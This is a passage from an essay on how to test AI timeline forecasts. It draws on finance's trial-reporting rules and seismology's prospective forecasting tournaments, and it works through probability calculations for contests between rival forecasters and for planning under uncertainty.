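The easiest rule to borrow from finance is to report the number of trials. Bailey and colleagues argue in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* that leaving it out "makes it impossible to assess the risk of overfitting". AI forecasters can follow this rule even when none of finance's formulas applies. If a modeller listed the dates from all 12 curves she tried, readers might see that ten fell in the 2030s and that she had published one of the other two.

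The list should separate versions the modeller considered publishing from checks made afterwards, so that nobody is penalised for checking their work as METR did. It should also include versions she dropped because the date seemed implausible, since these show how much her prior opinion shaped the forecast. They are easy to forget because rejecting them may have felt like common sense.

Few people can reconstruct such a list years later, so older models are better tested on new data. Bailey and colleagues praise two researchers, Leinweber and Sisk, who presented an investment strategy at a conference and promised to publish its results on the next six months of data. It didn't matter how many strategies they had already tried, because none of those trials could have used future prices. A forecaster can test a trend in AI capability the same way, by publishing one model and not changing it.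 She can't test a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive until it arrives or the period her forecast covers ends.

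## What track record would count as evidence?

Until transformative AI arrives, readers have to judge forecasters by their records on other questions. The table ranks five kinds of record from weakest to strongest.

| Record | Why it is stronger than the one above | What can still flatter it |
|---|---|---|
| A remembered success | – | Nobody knows how many other predictions, or other people, failed |
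| A self-graded scenario | The full text survives, so readers can count the misses too | The author decides which sentences count and how much |
| A reconstructed backtest | A formula does the scoring, and anyone can rerun it against a baseline | Whoever rebuilds the model knows what happened |
| A complete set of dated probabilities | The forecaster commits before the outcome, and readers can check calibration | The questions may be easy, and there is no rival |
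| A prospective contest against baselines on discriminating questions | Rivals answer the same questions under someone else's rules | The questions may be correlated, or irrelevant to transformative AI |

It is debatable whether the scenario or the backtest should rank higher as evidence. *AI 2027* has the advantage of having been written before the events. But the AI Futures Project could put the pace of 2025 at 65%, 75% or 84% of the scenario's prediction, depending on the weights. A frozen reconstruction leaves fewer choices of this kind, because the published model supplies the numbers. If someone invents a method today and tests it on old data, the result deserves less trust than a scenario written in advance.

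The biggest improvement comes from committing to a forecast before the outcome. The best evidence for this comes from earthquake research.

### How seismologists test forecasts

Seismologists also forecast rare events, and they have a history of disputing which predictions worked. In the early 2000s, a group working on California asked rival teams to submit forecasts by a fixed date, to be tested against later earthquakes. According to *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (2013), the organisers encouraged the teams to submit different models, in the hope that competition would be more useful than a single consensus model. The project grew into the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), which by 2018 was testing more than 400 models and model versions at four centres.

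*The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability* (Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules for testing earthquake forecasts. Each team usually states how many earthquakes it expects in each cell of a map and each range of magnitudes, with nothing left to adjust later. Everyone agrees beforehand on the source of the earthquake data and the scoring, and neither the teams nor the testers may reinterpret the data afterwards. Teams whose forecasts change over time submit their code, and the testing centre runs it.

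These rules can change the result. One team combined the most successful California earthquake model with other models and fitted the hybrids to earthquakes from 2006 to 2010. Five hybrids were significantly better than the original model on those earthquakes, even after a penalty for their extra parameters. *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California* (Bayona, Savran and colleagues, 2022) then tested 16 hybrids on the 40 earthquakes of similar size that struck between 2011 and 2020, and found that none was significantly better than the original.

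Forty earthquakes is a small sample, and at least seven of them struck near Ridgecrest within three days in July 2019. The hybrids may therefore have a small advantage that the test couldn't detect. Still, anyone who relied on the backtest would have been too confident in the hybrids.

AI forecasters can copy CSEP's procedures but can't get nearly as much data. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California* describes a test of over 50,000 next-day forecasts from 27 models against 597 earthquakes. A timeline forecast is more like a 50-year forecast of large earthquakes. As Schorlemmer and colleagues point out, such a forecast can fail early if an earthquake happens that the model treats as impossible, but strictly speaking it can't succeed until the 50 years are over. They suggest, among other things, testing the model's components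 separately, as analysts have done with the inputs to Cotra's biological anchors.

### A protocol for AI forecasts

Sarma and colleagues call for frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with a running record of each forecaster's accuracy. If organisers adopted rules like CSEP's, along with the safeguards against selection that finance researchers recommend, a tournament could work like this:

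1. The organiser publishes the full list of questions, with a deadline and a source for each, and every entrant answers all of them.
2. Entrants who use a model submit its code, its data and an update rule, which sets out what new data the model may use and when. The organiser runs the code.
3. Each entrant reports how many versions they tried and what arrival date each version gave.
4. A judge with no ties to the entrants or to AI companies settles the questions. The organiser decides in advance what happens if a benchmark closes or changes.
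5. The organiser enters "no change", the long-run trend and the recent trend as baselines.
6. Before any results come in, the organiser groups together questions that a single event could settle, and scores each group as one observation.
7. The organiser publishes every forecast and every score, including those of entrants who drop out.

The update rule matters because one event can make a fixed forecast useless. In Japan, one-year earthquake forecasts became meaningless after the magnitude-9 earthquake of 2011, because the earthquakes it triggered dominated the data that followed. A new training method could make a forecast of AI benchmarks useless in the same way. An update rule submitted in advance lets the model be adjusted for such an event without giving the entrant a chance to improve it in other ways.

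Grouping also has to account for who produced the data, since METR supplied most of the quantitative results in Costa's audit.

CSEP is also a precedent for publishing every forecast. *A Benchmark Database of Ten Years of Prospective Next-Day Earthquake Forecasts* (2025) releases the forecasts of 25 automated models from nine research groups.

A two-year contest gives weaker results than a ten-year one. *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010) discusses the same trade-off between robust results and a short experiment. Running a new round every year would help, and would also show which forecasters improve. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. By the second year, the machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, while the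 superforecasters still underestimated progress.

Sarma and colleagues also want independent teams to rebuild influential models and look for assumptions under which they fail. This is quicker than a contest because no forecast has to resolve first. For example, titotal found errors in the *AI 2027* model within months of its publication.

### Two rival views and five questions

Suppose forecaster A expects AI to automate AI research by the end of 2028, and forecaster B expects this in the 2040s. To compare them soon, an organiser needs discriminating questions, which resolve soon and to which A and B assign clearly different probabilities. The five questions below would all resolve by the end of June 2028. The probabilities are invented, and a real organiser would adjust the questions' thresholds until A and B disagreed by about this much.

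| Question | Earlier result | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an outside evaluator's report imply that AI makes a leading company's AI progress at least three times as fast? | About 1.7 times at Anthropic | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| In a randomised trial, do AI researchers finish projects at least twice as fast with AI as without it? | Programmers were 19% slower with the AI tools of early 2025 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
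| In blind comparisons, do reviewers prefer AI-designed evaluations to METR's own at least half the time? | METR's staff considered none of the AI designs useful | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Do a company's models complete 80% of the real research tasks that take its staff two hours? | They managed this for tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Is the same models' 80% time horizon on METR-style tasks still at least ten times as long as on real research tasks? | 33 to 41 times as long | 1/3 | 2/3 |

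The trend baselines also give different dates. A 12-minute horizon has to double 3.3 times to reach two hours. Counting from the end of 2026, it would get there in late 2028 if it doubles every seven months, or in early 2028 if it doubles every four.

Suppose two forecasters, A and B, predict the answers to five yes-or-no questions, and on each question one gives "yes" a probability of 2/3 and the other gives it 1/3. Each answer then favours the forecaster who thought it more likely by 2 to 1. If all five answers favour A and the questions are independent, the combined evidence favours A by 2⁵ to 1, or 32 to 1. A reader who began by giving A and B equal weight would then give A 97% of the weight.

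Even if A's probabilities are exactly right, there is only a 13% chance that all five answers will favour A, and a 21% chance that most will favour B.

The questions also aren't independent, since the same few companies and models would settle most of them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a single cause, such as a better training method, decides all five in favour of the same forecaster. Otherwise, the answers are independent. This gives each pair of questions a correlation of 0.1. The chance that all five favour A is then:

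If A's probabilities are right: 0.1 × 2/3 + 0.9 × (2/3)⁵ = 18.5%

If B's probabilities are right: 0.1 × 1/3 + 0.9 × (1/3)⁵ = 3.7%

The likelihood ratio falls from 32:1 to 5:1. If B is right, five independent answers would all favour A only 0.4% of the time, so even a small chance of a common cause explains the result much better.

An all-or-nothing cause is an extreme kind of correlation. The table compares it with milder kinds, using a rough calculation that replaces the number of questions, five, with the effective sample size.

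| Correlation | One cause may decide everything | Rough figure for milder dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 to 1 | 32 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 5 to 1 | 12 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 3.4 to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

This is why the list includes the gap between METR-style tasks and real research. A better training method might lengthen time horizons on both equally, which would help A on the other questions but leave the gap unchanged. If the common cause can affect only the other four questions, the total at a correlation of 0.1 is 11 to 1 instead of 5 to 1.

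These odds concern only A's and B's short-term forecasts. As with any short-term record, doubt about the link between those forecasts and the arrival date reduces the odds further. If there is an even chance that the link holds, odds of 5 to 1 (83%) fall to 2 to 1 (0.5 × 83% + 0.5 × 50% = 67%). All five questions together then provide no more evidence than one question seemed to provide at the start.

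If the link is wrong, the answers are not evidence about the date. In 1990, someone might have thought that only a machine with general intelligence could beat the world chess champion, and so treated such a win as a sign that human-level AI was close. A program beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but human-level AI did not follow soon after. Similarly, AI might do well on all five research questions and still be unable to decide which problems are worth working on.

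### Finding questions that matter

Forecasters can reduce this risk by stating in advance how each answer would change their view of the final event. The Forecasting Research Institute developed a method for this. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Conditional Trees* on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asking each for a probability of extinction and then for earlier events that would change it. They used the answers to write 75 questions that could be resolved. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how their probability of extinction would change if it happened or didn't.

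A question is informative if its answer would probably change someone's mind by a lot. For example, suppose a forecaster gives a catastrophe a 25% chance and some earlier event a 20% chance. If the earlier event happens, her probability of catastrophe will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7%. If her uncertainty about the catastrophe is measured by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is her probability that it happens, she expects the answer to remove about 5% of it. A question about a shocking event she considers almost impossible would score much lower, because she would probably learn nothing from the answer.

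Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. But even the best question overall, about AI causing deaths on a large scale, removed only 6.3% of the uncertainty. The best of the popular questions removed 0.28%.

These figures come from only eight people, who made very quick estimates of how they *expected* to change their minds. They may react differently when the events happen, which nobody can check until the questions resolve. The method is also slow and expensive. But an organiser could easily replace extinction with "AI automates AI research by the end of 2028" and ask A and B for the same conditional probabilities. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) already lets the public give conditional probabilities for four of the extinction questions.

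### Could such a contest fail?

Rival forecasters may agree on everything until shortly before the event they disagree about. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a 2023 project that supports this. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked 11 people worried about an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 11 sceptics to find questions resolving by 2030 that would change their minds. After eight weeks, one of the best questions was expected to narrow the gap between the groups from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities, which people often argue about, didn't seem to matter much to the disagreement.

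That project was about danger, and disagreements about dates should be easier to test. Both groups gave AI about a 90% chance of outperforming people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, so much of their disagreement was about what would happen after that. A and B disagree about 2028, which is close. If A gives automated research a 50% chance by the end of that year and B gives it 5%, the result would favour A by 10 to 1 if it arrives and B by 1.9 to 1 if it doesn't. But a contest in the 2020s may not be able to distinguish B from someone who expects automated research in the 2060s, and the organiser should say so in the results.

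Another problem is that companies train their models to do well on benchmarks. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, the best score rose from about 43% in 2020 to 86.4% in 2023. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing MMLU answer options 57% of the time, which suggests it may have seen the questions in training. They also report that Meta entered a specially tuned version of a model on a public leaderboard.

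A forecaster who correctly predicts an inflated benchmark score still deserves credit, but the score is weaker evidence about when AI will automate research. Organisers can keep their questions informative by using secret tasks written after the models finish training, and by asking about the results of real work. They should still expect popular questions to influence companies, just as Moore's law began as an observation about computer chips and became a target for the whole industry.

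The hardest problem is access to data. Sarma and colleagues say the most informative evidence about AI's role in AI research, such as companies' records of code changes and internal measures of productivity, is proprietary. Even training compute was missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems in Costa's audit. Staff members' own estimates are a poor substitute. In the trial that found programmers were 19% slower with AI, the programmers believed it had made them 20% faster.

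An evaluator with access to a company's data could settle a question by publishing only "yes" or "no", which would reveal much less than the data. The company would have to agree before the contest began, because otherwise it could choose to cooperate only when the answer was flattering. If it withdrew, the organiser should list the question as unresolved and name the company. Companies may still refuse to take part. The contest would then have to drop the example's questions about real research and rely on weaker ones.

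### Using a forecast that nobody has validated

People have to make plans before any such contest ends. It is sensible for them to use wider intervals than most forecasters publish, but stretching one forecaster's interval is a poor way to get them. Suppose A gives an 80% chance that AI research will be automated by the end of 2030, and B gives 10%. A reader who trusts them equally should average the two and give it 45%, with much of the remaining probability in the 2040s. The median would probably fall in the 2030s, so a plan based only on the median would prepare for a decade that neither forecaster considers the most likely.

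Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments build up technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems and ways of tracking their capabilities, since these would help whether advanced AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. They suggest reconsidering other plans when something observable happens, for example if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it automates more than half of AI research. Governments can wait for signs of job losses before helping displaced workers, but they need years to prepare the programmes.

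Sarma and colleagues concede that many preparations under this approach would not be ready in time if the shortest timelines prove right. They also warn against relying on automatic triggers, because AI has already passed several remarkable thresholds without much change in policy.

Other decisions depend on the date, and for those the best available estimate is better than none. The usual argument for acting early is that being unprepared for transformative AI would do far more harm than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues reply that this argument can justify almost any amount of spending, and that premature rules do harm that is hard to see, such as preventing research that would otherwise be done.

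Comparing a precaution's cost with the loss it would prevent shows how accurate the forecast needs to be. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a $20 billion loss if AI automates AI research by the end of 2030. It is worth paying for if the probability is above 5%. A's 80% and B's 10% both justify it, so it doesn't matter which is the better forecaster. If the precaution costs $10 billion, the probability has to be above 50%. A reader who trusts A and B equally would put the probability at 45% and should decide against the precaution. If a contest then favoured A by 2 to 1, the reader's probability would rise to 57%, and the precaution would be worth paying for.
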